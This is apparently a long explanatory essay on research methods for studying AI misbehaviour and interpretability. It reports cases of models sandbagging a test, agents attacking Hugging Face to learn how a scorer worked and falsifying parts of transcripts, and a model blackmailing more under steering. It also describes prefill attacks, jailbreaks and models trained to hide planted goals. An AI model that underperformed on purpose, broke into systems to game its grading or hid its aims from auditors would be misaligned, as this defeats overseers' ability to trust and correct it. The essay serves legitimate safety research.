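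After building more than 20 environments, Gerson and Aditya recommended five design principles in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. The behaviour being studied should have no obvious cause, and known habits of the model should not predict it. The user's wishes should be clear, nothing in the environment should nudge the model towards the behaviour, and the situation should be realistic. These principles can conflict. In one of their environments, some models cheated at a number-guessing game by reading the file that held the answer. The cheating was surprising, but the setup was unrealistic because a sensible test would not leave its answer where the models could read it, so they may have taken the file for part of the puzzle.

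Gerson and Aditya also examined *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They told DeepSeek R1 that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, its developers would not release it and would make it unlearn things. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly everything right. Its chain of thought suggested that it believed the user wanted a low score. When the researchers rewrote the documents in two ways to remove this impression, the rate of low scores fell to 6.5% and 4.2%, close to what ordinary errors would produce. The rewrites also made the documents longer and moved the warning or labelled it as meant for developers, so R1 may have both understood the user better and given less weight to the consequences. The finding that confusion explained everything is therefore probably too strong, but the original result was clearly poor evidence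 that R1 wanted to be released.

### An incident that nobody staged

Gerson and Aditya found that current models seldom show the behaviour researchers want to study outside contrived situations, though they thought realistic coding tasks might be an exception. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, about 700 of the company's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident left a very large amount of material for studying motives, though nobody had designed it as an experiment.

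OpenAI invited three outside researchers, including Cotra, to study the records at its offices. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. The agents were looking for a way to get passing marks, and many had tasks that an unintended flaw in the evaluation had made impossible. Before this investigation, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had given a simpler explanation, that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

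Google DeepMind separates accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended, from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims of its own. This attack doesn't fit either category well. The confusion that explains Gemini's behaviour can't fully explain the attack, because the agents recognised in their reasoning that it lay outside their assigned tasks. But they were trying to pass a test, which is not much of an aim of their own. Researchers should remove impossible tasks from an environment they design, but the ones in this incident are worth studying because future evaluations will probably contain broken tasks too.

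The evidence has serious limits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and six days on site over three visits. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Some relevant activity was missing from the data, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the account notes otherwise. In 2021, Cotra had hoped that researchers would encounter serious problems while they still had time to study them properly.

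According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. METR now wants the companies to log these incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Previously, researchers could only build an environment or wait to find a real case by chance. If the companies agree, researchers would have a growing collection of real cases.

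The table below rates three of the settings on the five criteria. The ratings are judgements, and a researcher with different access or a different theory of change could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Criterion | Gemini 3 Pro training transcripts | Shutdown environment | Hugging Face incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to future systems | High: a frontier model during the training that shapes it | Medium: a capable agent in a contrived situation | High: many capable agents working together for days |
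| Phenomena likely to surface | High | Medium: one striking behaviour, now largely explained | High |
| Proxy tasks likely to exist | Medium: unclear until the team set goals | High: change the instructions and count compliance | Medium: researchers can test single explanations but can't easily repeat the whole event |
| Use under several theories of change | High | Medium: mostly about motives and instructions | High: motives, monitoring and cooperation between agents |
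| Neglectedness | High, because few people have access | Low: several groups have studied it | High, but access depends on OpenAI |

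## Behaviour found in real models or behaviour built on purpose

In all three settings in the table above, the behaviour appeared without anyone training a model to produce it. Researchers can also create the behaviour on purpose, in what are called model organisms. Google DeepMind's team doesn't count these as robustly useful settings. A reader who otherwise welcomed the team's change of direction objected to this in a comment on the December post, because they thought model organisms would usually be the better guide to future systems.

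### The exchange under the December post

The reader and the team agree that every task is a proxy task while the systems that matter don't exist, so the question is which proxies are better. A researcher can study a problem that current models have and that resembles a later one, or can build a model that has the later problem. The reader favoured building because future systems will probably be very expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and perhaps scheming against the people who test them. A fault in a chatbot that is unaware it is being tested may have little in common with the problems of those systems.

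The reader's example was the *prefill attack*, in which a researcher writes the opening words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Google DeepMind found this crude method to be the best available way to extract secret knowledge from models. The reader thought it works because current models are not very clever and don't check for it, and expected it to work less well as models improve, even if nobody trains them to resist it. A team that compares methods on today's models might therefore recommend prefilling shortly before it becomes less effective.

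The reader proposed testing this now by telling a model organism about prefill attacks, either in its prompt or through *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which means training a model on invented documents that describe something as fact until the model acts as though it were true. The reader conceded that such a model would not be a robustly useful setting and might give the opposite result from ordinary models. But researchers would learn more from it about whether prefilling will keep working.

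Nanda replied that some of these future properties don't require a specially built model. Researchers can easily simulate a system that is expensive to evaluate, and current models already show some awareness of their situation. He thought that prompts could imitate scheming too, though less convincingly. (Nanda reserves the term "model organism" for fine-tuned models, so he would accept some prompted setups as robustly useful if they weren't too contrived.)

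He was happy for people to build a model organism to test one specific thing they expect to see later, but he doubted that exploring one freely would lead to useful discoveries. This seems right, because a model organism contains only what its builders put there and the side effects of their training, so anything surprising found in it is probably a side effect.

The reader agreed that free exploration should be done in real models, and added that it can help researchers make model organisms more realistic. The reader and Nanda still disagreed about research on methods. The reader wanted more of it to use model organisms, and thought that giving models artificial properties was currently more useful than solving the problems they already have. Nanda much preferred to use a real model whenever one offered a good proxy, as Sonnet did for evaluation awareness.

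Google DeepMind recommends studying both behaviour built on purpose and behaviour found in real models. To catch scheming AIs, it suggests building a model with a known goal and asking others to find the goal. To detect deception, it suggests looking for real cases, such as a model that faked its tests and is then asked about them. It is less keen on building a general replica of a misaligned future model for studying many behaviours at once.

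### The value of a known answer

Sonnet 4.5's behaviour arose naturally, so researchers had no known answer to check their explanations against. Lindsey's team began the steering work to see what would happen if they pushed the model towards thinking it was in real use, and it blackmailed more. However, according to Google DeepMind's account, several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it blackmail anyone. The vectors that did increase blackmail might have truly stopped Sonnet from suspecting a test, or they might have disturbed something else.

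Lindsey's team had to judge each vector by whether it suppressed evaluation awareness. They couldn't choose the one that produced the most blackmail, because they wanted to measure the rate of misbehaviour. But a model can stop mentioning a test and still recognise it.

If researchers train a model to do one thing when it detects a test and another in ordinary use, they know what behaviour a successful intervention should bring back, which they may not know when they find a behaviour in a real model. Google DeepMind cites Hua and colleagues, who used synthetic document fine-tuning to study evaluation awareness in an open model, which researchers outside the large companies can freely examine and alter.

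The hidden-goal exercise by Marks and colleagues, usually called an *auditing game*, has the same advantage. Knowing the answer lets researchers grade a method, but the search can still be unrealistic, as it was in this exercise, where suspicious documents remained in the data.

Researchers can sometimes check their results even when they study behaviour found in a real model. Google DeepMind suggests trying to extract harmful knowledge from a model that developers have trained well to refuse harmful requests. The refusals come from ordinary safety training, and researchers can check whether the extracted information is correct. However, this tests whether a method can recover withheld facts, and goals may be much harder to recover.

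### One behaviour built in four ways

A single model organism can't show whether a result depends on how that organism was built, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They gave each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, to four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

The researchers trained two copies of the model on chat transcripts in which an assistant displays the behaviour. They trained the other two on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which a made-up model called PRISM-4 showed it. In both cases, the model plays the part of PRISM-4 during the audit. Models trained this way often confessed when someone simply asked, which a scheming model presumably wouldn't do, so the researchers trained every copy not to confess. They used two methods. One only trains the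 model to imitate good answers, and the other also penalises confessions.

An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. The agent could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them described it. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every pairing of model and tool.

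| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or writing the user's next message, with the agent devising its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
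| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The averages hide large differences between the four ways of building a model. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned by imitation not to confess, and in 82.6% on those also penalised for confessing. On transcript-trained models, the helper tools helped only modestly, and most of that improvement disappeared when training had penalised confession.

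Tools that read or alter a model's activations followed a similar pattern. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models, success stayed at about 34%. A team that had built only one kind of model could have concluded that these tools work or that they don't, depending on which kind it built.

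Sheshadri and colleagues included prefills among the prompts they trained the models to resist, and on those models plain prefilling worked no better than chatting. This fits the reader's warning that prefilling could lose its value. But prefilling became useful again, at least on the easier models, when a helper model wrote many different prefills. The experiment doesn't test the reader's stronger prediction that models would learn to resist prefills without being trained to.

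*AuditBench* makes the auditing agent's job easier in one respect, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent knows to look for one. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in twenty has a hidden aim, and that an audit flags 60% of those models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would flag 30 with a hidden aim and 95 without, so only 24% of its alarms would be correct. A test in which every model has a planted behaviour can't measure how often an audit flags harmless models.

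### Traces and damage from training

Building a behaviour into a model can leave traces that make it too easy to find. Minder and colleagues detected them by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, on text that has nothing to do with the trained behaviour. In symbols, they calculated

*d* = average of [*a*(fine-tuned) − *a*(original)],

where each *a* is a model's activations on the same piece of text. They then translated *d* into words. In one example, a model had come to love cats after training on nothing but sequences of numbers, and the word "cat" appeared near the top of the list.

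An interpretability tool that succeeds on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, may only be detecting traces of the narrow fine-tuning used to create it. Minder and colleagues argue that this kind of fine-tuning, in which nearly all the examples push in the same direction, may make model organisms poor stand-ins for more broadly trained models. They recommend mixing ordinary conversations into the training data.

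Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this remedy can cause other problems. They argue that builders should check whether a model organism still has its general abilities, and whether its reasoning and activations still look like those of the original model, as well as whether it shows the planted behaviour. They list eleven earlier projects, all of which measured the behaviour, but none of which they credit with a full measurement of general chat quality. (The list may be slightly harsh. It credits *AuditBench* only with measuring the behaviour, although Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether their models had become worse at following instructions.)

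To see whether such damage matters, Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small models that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car. That training had taught the models to answer only yes or no. They scored 85.7% of the original model's level on a test of conversation, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked, where 100% means indistinguishable from the original. When someone asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reasons, which made the rule harder to discover.

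Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with the same rules but a different method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to copy a target answer. The retrained models recovered much of what the earlier versions had lost. The researchers then ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Changes in the quality measures accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement.

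The same pattern appeared in 19 models with harmless quirks. The logit lens's success had a correlation of 0.76 with a model's general knowledge and 0.61 with its conversational ability. Two of these models showed their quirk about 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself uselessly in ordinary conversation. Words related to the quirk turned up more often in the other model's activations. Someone who checked only how often the quirk appeared would have considered the two models interchangeable.

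Mixing in ordinary conversations did not reliably prevent the damage. Some of the models trained on a mixture of quirk transcripts and chat did worse in conversation, and their reasoning looked less natural. Models trained on synthetic documents had the readable traces that Minder and colleagues had warned about. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend DPO, advise against adding chat data without checking its effect, and propose blending the finished model with the original:

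*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *qW*(trained).

Each *W* is the full set of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At *q* = 1 the organism keeps all of its new training, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. The builder looks for a value in between that keeps the behaviour but removes most of the damage.

These studies suggest that building a model organism can distort results in either direction. It can leave traces that make a tool look better than it is, or cause damage that makes the logit lens look worse. Researchers therefore need to check which distortion a particular model has, because they can't correct for artificiality by trusting every result from a model organism a little less.

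This evidence has limits. The models in the two older collections were tiny by current standards, with one or two billion weights, and correlations across 19 of them can't establish that better general ability caused the logit lens to work. Wang and colleagues also assume that a realistic model organism should resemble the model it came from, which is reasonable for a slight bias picked up in training. As an example, they built models that favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, and the quality measures again tracked how well an auditing agent did. But a model that had developed aims of its own over long training might differ from the original throughout, and resemblance would then be the wrong standard.

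*AuditBench* and the work by Wang and colleagues both show that the choice of training method can change how useful a tool appears. Neither compares behaviour built on purpose with behaviour that arose by itself, so they don't show which method produces models most like a naturally misaligned one.

### Structural proxies

Another way to study future problems without building them, proposed in 2026, is to use a *structural proxy*. This is a problem that current AI systems have naturally and that seems to come from the same process as a future problem, even if the two look quite different. People who build model organisms often start from a behaviour, such as collusion between AIs, and construct a situation in which it appears. A researcher looking for a structural proxy starts from the process that would produce the behaviour and looks for a different problem that this process already causes.

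The proposal's first example is *value generalisation*, meaning whether the values a model learns in training carry over to new situations as its developers intended. Its proxy for this is the *adversarial attack*, in which an attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an image model classifies it as something else. Some altered pictures fool many different models, so the attack must depend on something general about how these models learn.

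One suggested cause is that image models learn from still pictures, while people see a continuous, moving world. Some of the altered pictures also fool people who see them for only a fraction of a second. Language models have a similar weakness. Attackers can replace one token at a time until they find a string of text that makes several models obey forbidden requests. Readable strings that do this are much harder to find, but people can sometimes understand how they work.

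The proposal suggests that these attacks may be the clearest sign that a model learned something different from what its developers intended, and that its good results on ordinary tests may be superficial. People usually treat the attacks as misuse, in which an outsider hijacks an otherwise sound model. If the proposal is right, a filter that blocks known attacks is useful protection but teaches researchers little about alignment. A training method that made an image model classify every image the way a person would, even under attack, would be much more encouraging.

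The argument depends on the two problems having a common cause, which nobody has shown. An attacker searches through many strange inputs for one that makes the model fail, and a model might handle those inputs badly while applying its values sensibly in every situation it is likely to encounter. A partial test would be to check whether models made resistant to attack also behave more as intended in unfamiliar situations that no attacker designed. If they don't, the resemblance between the two problems is probably superficial.

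The second example is *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center. Suppose an AI knows things that its supervisors don't, and they want to train it to report what it knows. They can reward it for correct answers to questions they can check. But on those questions, an honest AI gives the same answers as an AI that predicts what its supervisors would believe, so the training rewards both equally. Their answers differ only on questions the supervisors can't check.

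The proxy here is unfaithful reporting in current models. A report is *faithful* if it comes from the internal process it claims to describe, a stricter requirement than correctness. Language models often repeat common misconceptions and adopt the beliefs of the person they are talking to. But researchers have also found representations of the world inside them, and have trained some to describe their own internal computations fairly accurately. A researcher could use these models to study whether an AI represents what it believes about the world separately from what people expect to hear, and whether training can make its reports come from what it believes.

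Starting from the process also helps researchers see which projects don't address the problem. For example, many people want to make models give consistent answers across conversations. A consistent model gives one account of the world, but that account could still be the one its supervisors expect. Someone who judged progress by consistency alone could improve a model's consistency for years without making its reports more honest.

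The proposal's author admits that the approach assumes some continuity between the processes that cause problems today and those that will cause them in future. More powerful AIs may well present problems with no close equivalent today, such as advanced forms of situational awareness, and the systems that matter might work on different principles. These are largely the properties that the commenter on the December post wanted people to build into models.

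Failure on a structural proxy is more informative than success. If researchers can't make a current model's reports faithful, they have some reason to doubt they could do so for a more capable one. If they succeed, the method might still fail on an AI that recognises when people are checking its reports. The author accepts this asymmetry and suggests planning on the assumption that problems will grow faster than solutions.

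### Matching the setting to the purpose

Exploration should start in real models, as both sides of the exchange agreed. Only real models can also provide evidence of how common a behaviour is. If a model organism shows its quirk 71% of the time, that figure reflects how its builders trained it and is not evidence of how often other models would develop the quirk.

Models given a behaviour on purpose are better for grading methods when natural cases have no reliable answer to check against. The results from *AuditBench* suggest that researchers should build the same behaviour in several ways and be cautious about recommending a tool that works on only one version. They should also include models with no planted behaviour, so that they can count false alarms.

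To test a method against a property that future systems may have, such as awareness of prefill attacks, researchers will usually have to train a model to have that property. The results are most convincing if researchers also give a second model similar training that doesn't instil it. If prefilling then fails on the aware model but works on the other, this is evidence that awareness caused the failure, rather than general damage from fine-tuning.

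Structural proxies are most useful for finding out how hard a problem is. They are less useful for choosing between methods, because the method that works best on altered photographs may have no equivalent for a language model's values.

Some problems are worth studying in both settings. For instance, a team working on evaluation awareness could first try several steering vectors on a built model whose behaviour outside tests is already known, and discard the vectors that fail to restore that behaviour. It could then apply the same method to a model like Sonnet. If the remaining vectors gave similar estimates of how often the real model misbehaves, the team would have better grounds for believing the figure than either experiment could give alone. If the estimates differed, as they did for blackmail with the vectors tried on Sonnet, the team would know that its built model had failed to capture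 something about the real one.

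## Setting a proxy task and a time limit

A team can pick a good setting and still waste a year in it. Google DeepMind uses proxy tasks to guard against this. The team wants a task from the start when a project begins with a known problem, but when it begins with curiosity, the task can wait until the researchers have something to test.

### Starting from a known problem

Google DeepMind calls a project *focused* if a proxy task guides it from the beginning. The researchers start with a theory of change and choose a problem they would have to solve for it to work, which becomes their North Star. They then turn it into a proxy task on today's models. The theory of change is why they think the project is worthwhile, and it usually stays the same throughout. They can refine the North Star, and they should replace the proxy task if it stops tracking the North Star.

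Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang's work on misleading cues in training data followed this order. Their theory of change was that developers would benefit from more direct control over what fine-tuning teaches, because they can't realistically remove some of these cues. For example, a very capable model might notice hints that it is in a training environment, and could learn to behave well only when it sees them. The North Star was to control fine-tuning in such cases. The proxy task ruled out the obvious remedies of discarding examples with the cue or adding examples without it.

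One method that failed was to remove the unwanted concept from the gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model's weights. What worked was *ablation*, which removes the concept from the activations while the model trains. If *u* is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, ablation replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

which have no component left along *u*. The model then has to fit the training data without using that direction. A concept may need several directions, in which case the researchers remove them all.

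Casademunt and Juang also changed datasets, but kept the same theory of change and basic task. Without the task, they would have had no clear reason to reject the gradient method. Google DeepMind's account gives no figures for the final method, so it is better evidence of how a focused project runs than of how well ablation works.

### What a pass is worth

Google DeepMind tests a proxy task by asking whether researchers who succeeded at it would believe they had made progress on the North Star. If they would not, they need another task.

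Bayes' rule shows what the answer depends on. Let π be the chance, before the test, that a method is a real advance. Let *t* be the chance that a real advance passes the task, and *f* the chance that a useless method passes. After a pass, the chance that the method is a real advance is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that one method in five is a real advance (π = 0.2) and that a real advance passes nine times in ten (*t* = 0.9).

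| Chance that a useless method passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

If useless methods pass half the time, researchers will still think a method that passes is probably useless. Making useless methods fail more often helps much more than making the task easier for good methods. Even if every good method passed, the researchers' probability that a passing method is good would rise only from 0.31 to 0.33.

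Researchers can estimate *f* by running a method they know is useless, such as one whose learned values are replaced with random numbers. They can also run a much simpler method. If it passes too, the complicated method may still work, but the task gives no reason to prefer it.

They can also imagine a bad method that would pass. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that only catches a model writing something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss a model that deceives people strategically. (A good task can also become a bad one if researchers optimise too hard for it.)

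### How sparse autoencoders passed the wrong test

Google DeepMind's team spent months improving the reconstruction scores of its sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but a poor SAE can do well on this measure.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations. They built the activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so they knew which directions an SAE should find. In the more realistic version, where some directions were active much more often than others, four leading SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

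The researchers then trained SAEs on activations from real language models but held part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. If the usual measures were good tests of whether an SAE had found meaningful components, these partly random SAEs should have scored far worse than normal ones.

| Measure | Normal SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
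| How well an AI could interpret the components | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few components | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making precise edits to what the model recalls | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs weren't entirely useless, because training could still adjust their other parts. In one version the directions could also move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. That allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. So the comparison doesn't give a clean value for *f*, but it does show that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. The last two rows also measure things people might want to do with an SAE, so researchers who replace reconstruction with a practical task still have to check what else would pass.

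In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from a task with a much stronger comparison. They reasoned that if SAEs would help with ambitious goals later, SAEs should already make something possible that wasn't easy before. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests containing a *jailbreak*, which is wording designed to get past a model's refusals. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

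They compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful components should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The researchers scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe was almost perfect, scoring 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE component could fit even the training data. A classifier built on about 20 components fit the training data and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

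They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered the probe's score by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered on the familiar data but mattered more on the unfamiliar data, and they could not have learned this from any reconstruction score.

Harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They used that many partly to avoid the streetlight effect, as they explain in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page.

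For each dataset, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares the best classifier chosen from a set of ordinary methods with the best one chosen after SAE-based classifiers are added to the set. The difference measures how much SAEs would help someone who already had good tools. With plenty of data, an SAE-based classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but overall performance was slightly worse with the SAEs than without them. SAEs also gave no advantage when data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. Newer SAE designs had better reconstruction scores than older ones but were not significantly better at these tasks. This is the most direct evidence that improving reconstruction had brought little practical benefit.

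At first, SAE-based classifiers that used every word of a text beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%, but the ordinary methods used only the last word. When the researchers built an ordinary method that could also use the whole text, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The researchers say that early gains shrank like this repeatedly, and that they had wanted SAEs to win.

A reader of the companion post doubted that even a perfect SAE would do well on these tasks. The researchers always took activations from the same layer, where the model might not represent the relevant concept clearly. Some concepts might also be combinations of many simpler ones, which would put a classifier limited to a few components at a disadvantage. If so, *t* is lower than it seems, and a failure is weaker evidence. With the illustrative numbers above and *f* at 0.1, a failure lowers belief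 from 0.2 to 0.03 if real advances pass nine times in ten, but only to 0.12 if they pass half the time. Someone who replied didn't expect the choice of layer to matter much, but agreed that the results provide little evidence about SAEs as a tool for pure discovery.

SAEs have done best at discovery. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best components for separating harmful requests from harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking at punctuation. The researchers fixed the data, which helped the linear probe too, so their comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find sentences that a grammar dataset had wrongly labelled as correct. They could also find such problems with ordinary probes, but SAEs made it considerably easier. They suggest that SAEs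 might beat other methods on a benchmark that gave people a lot of interpretability work and little time.

Google DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority after these results but kept SAEs as a tool. The team says it could not have made this decision with any confidence by studying reconstruction error.

### Starting from curiosity

An *exploratory* project begins with a setting but no proxy task. The researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, then look for a proxy task that would show whether they have found anything real. They can choose a task to fit what they found, as long as they could fail it. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular change to the model.

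The prediction should be about behaviour. Suppose one result is that an SAE component appears to represent evaluation awareness, and another is that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts makes a model blackmail people more often. The second would impress Google DeepMind more, because anyone can check it, while the first depends on trusting the SAE.

While using SAEs to study why models make things up, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across components that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. They guessed that models represent which names they recognise. To test this, they steered with those components, and could make a model invent facts instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked something simple. Google DeepMind finds this test convincing because the search that found the components had nothing to do with refusing to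 answer. Normally the test would be weak, since many vectors might disrupt a model's ability to say "I don't know".

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model also came out of an exploratory project. The researchers set a task only once they suspected that the base model already had the necessary skills. The task was to recover the reasoning model's performance while interfering with the base model as little as possible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (October 2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models while steering only 12% of tokens. They concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning abilities before anyone trains them to reason.

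In the 2026 version of the paper, Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models with a more elaborate hybrid. They sorted sentences from each reasoning model's chain of thought into between 5 and 15 categories by what each contributed to the reasoning. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model towards the words the reasoning model would write. The base model generates the text, but when the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

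They used SAEs to find the categories, but tiny ones compared with those in most interpretability work, which can have over 100,000 components. When the researchers retrained one of them five times from different random starting points, an average of 93.3% of its components matched between runs, compared with roughly 30% in other researchers' work on large SAEs. So SAEs were useful here for a narrower job than the one for which Google DeepMind had found them disappointing.

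The researchers measured success as

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base),

where each term is the share of problems that a model answers correctly. This is 0% if the hybrid does no better than the base model and 100% if it matches the reasoning model. The table gives their results on 500 mathematics problems for the three largest reasoning models, each with 32 billion weights.

| Reasoning model | Extra training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered |
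|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | Imitating a stronger model's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

On three sets of math problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but 11% for models trained by imitation. The October conclusion was therefore too broad. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to teach a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation seems to teach it new ones. The researchers found this by repeating the task on more models, so they would have been wrong to stop after passing it once.

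They also tested whether hybrids could do well with random components. On two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap over two of the problem sets. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrids worse than the base models alone, at −28% and −13%. Choosing the category at random recovered between 20% and 28%. These controls make the hybrid a far better proxy task than reconstruction error, because they show that a method that has learned nothing about reasoning does badly on it.

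The controls don't settle whether the base model already had the ability. Since the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's words, some of the skill may have come from the vectors. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a simpler experiment, with vectors calculated directly from activations. Adding these vectors made a reasoning model backtrack, even when they came from the base model, but didn't make the base model backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their poor results for imitation might mean they failed to find the right vectors.

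Google DeepMind often recommends combining the two approaches, especially to people new to research. Researchers start in a robustly useful setting, choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to keep it. The team did this with the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts. A poor first task does little harm because the researchers expect to replace it.

### Two weeks at a time

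A *time-box* is a period of exploration whose length the researchers fix in advance. Google DeepMind aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, and says the right length depends on how many people are involved and how long the experiments take. During the time-box, the researchers don't have to think about proxy tasks. But at least once every few days, they should stop and ask what the main idea is, whether they have found anything interesting, which lines of work look most promising and whether they are spending too long on a side issue.

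At the end of the fixed period, researchers try to find a proxy task, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they make a real effort and can't find one, the team treats this as a bad sign and recommends moving on. They can extend the project once, for another fixed period. Researchers who go through several rounds without confirming anything interesting should consider switching to focused projects for a while. The team thinks this will also make them better at exploring.

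Finding nothing within the time limit is a reason to stop, just as a failed search under the lamp is a reason to look elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of research directions are productive, that a productive one has a 70% chance of showing some sign of it in any two weeks, and that an unproductive one never does. After two weeks with no sign, the chance that the direction is productive falls from 30% to about 11%. After a two-week extension, still without a sign, it is about 4%. A new direction, with a 30% chance of being productive, is then far more promising.

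With only two weeks, the researchers need methods they can try quickly. Google DeepMind recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering, simple probes and reading the chain of thought before trying anything more complicated. In the shutdown study, the team needed only the chain of thought and some changes to the prompt. More complicated methods have more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and on the largest models they can take a lot of compute.

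The team says interpretability researchers, itself included, tend to prefer methods that are intellectually satisfying. It still wants people to invent new methods, but only after they have found an important task on which the standard ones fail. They should then work out why those methods fail and compare the new method with them. Whether a method counts as "simple" also depends on what a team already has, because a complicated tool that someone else has built and trained may be quicker to use than a basic one the team would have to build.

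### When to explore for longer

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people, works with looser limits. Its members take an interesting question or behaviour and try everything they can think of until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

In one project from his group, led by Christina Lu, the researchers set out to understand "the Assistant", the character that a chat model adopts when it talks to users. They spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then noticed that the direction of greatest variation in the activations they were studying seemed to represent the Assistant. This gave them a proxy task, which was to test whether holding a model's activations at a high value along that direction would make it resist jailbreaks better and flatter users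 less, without losing its abilities. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the start.

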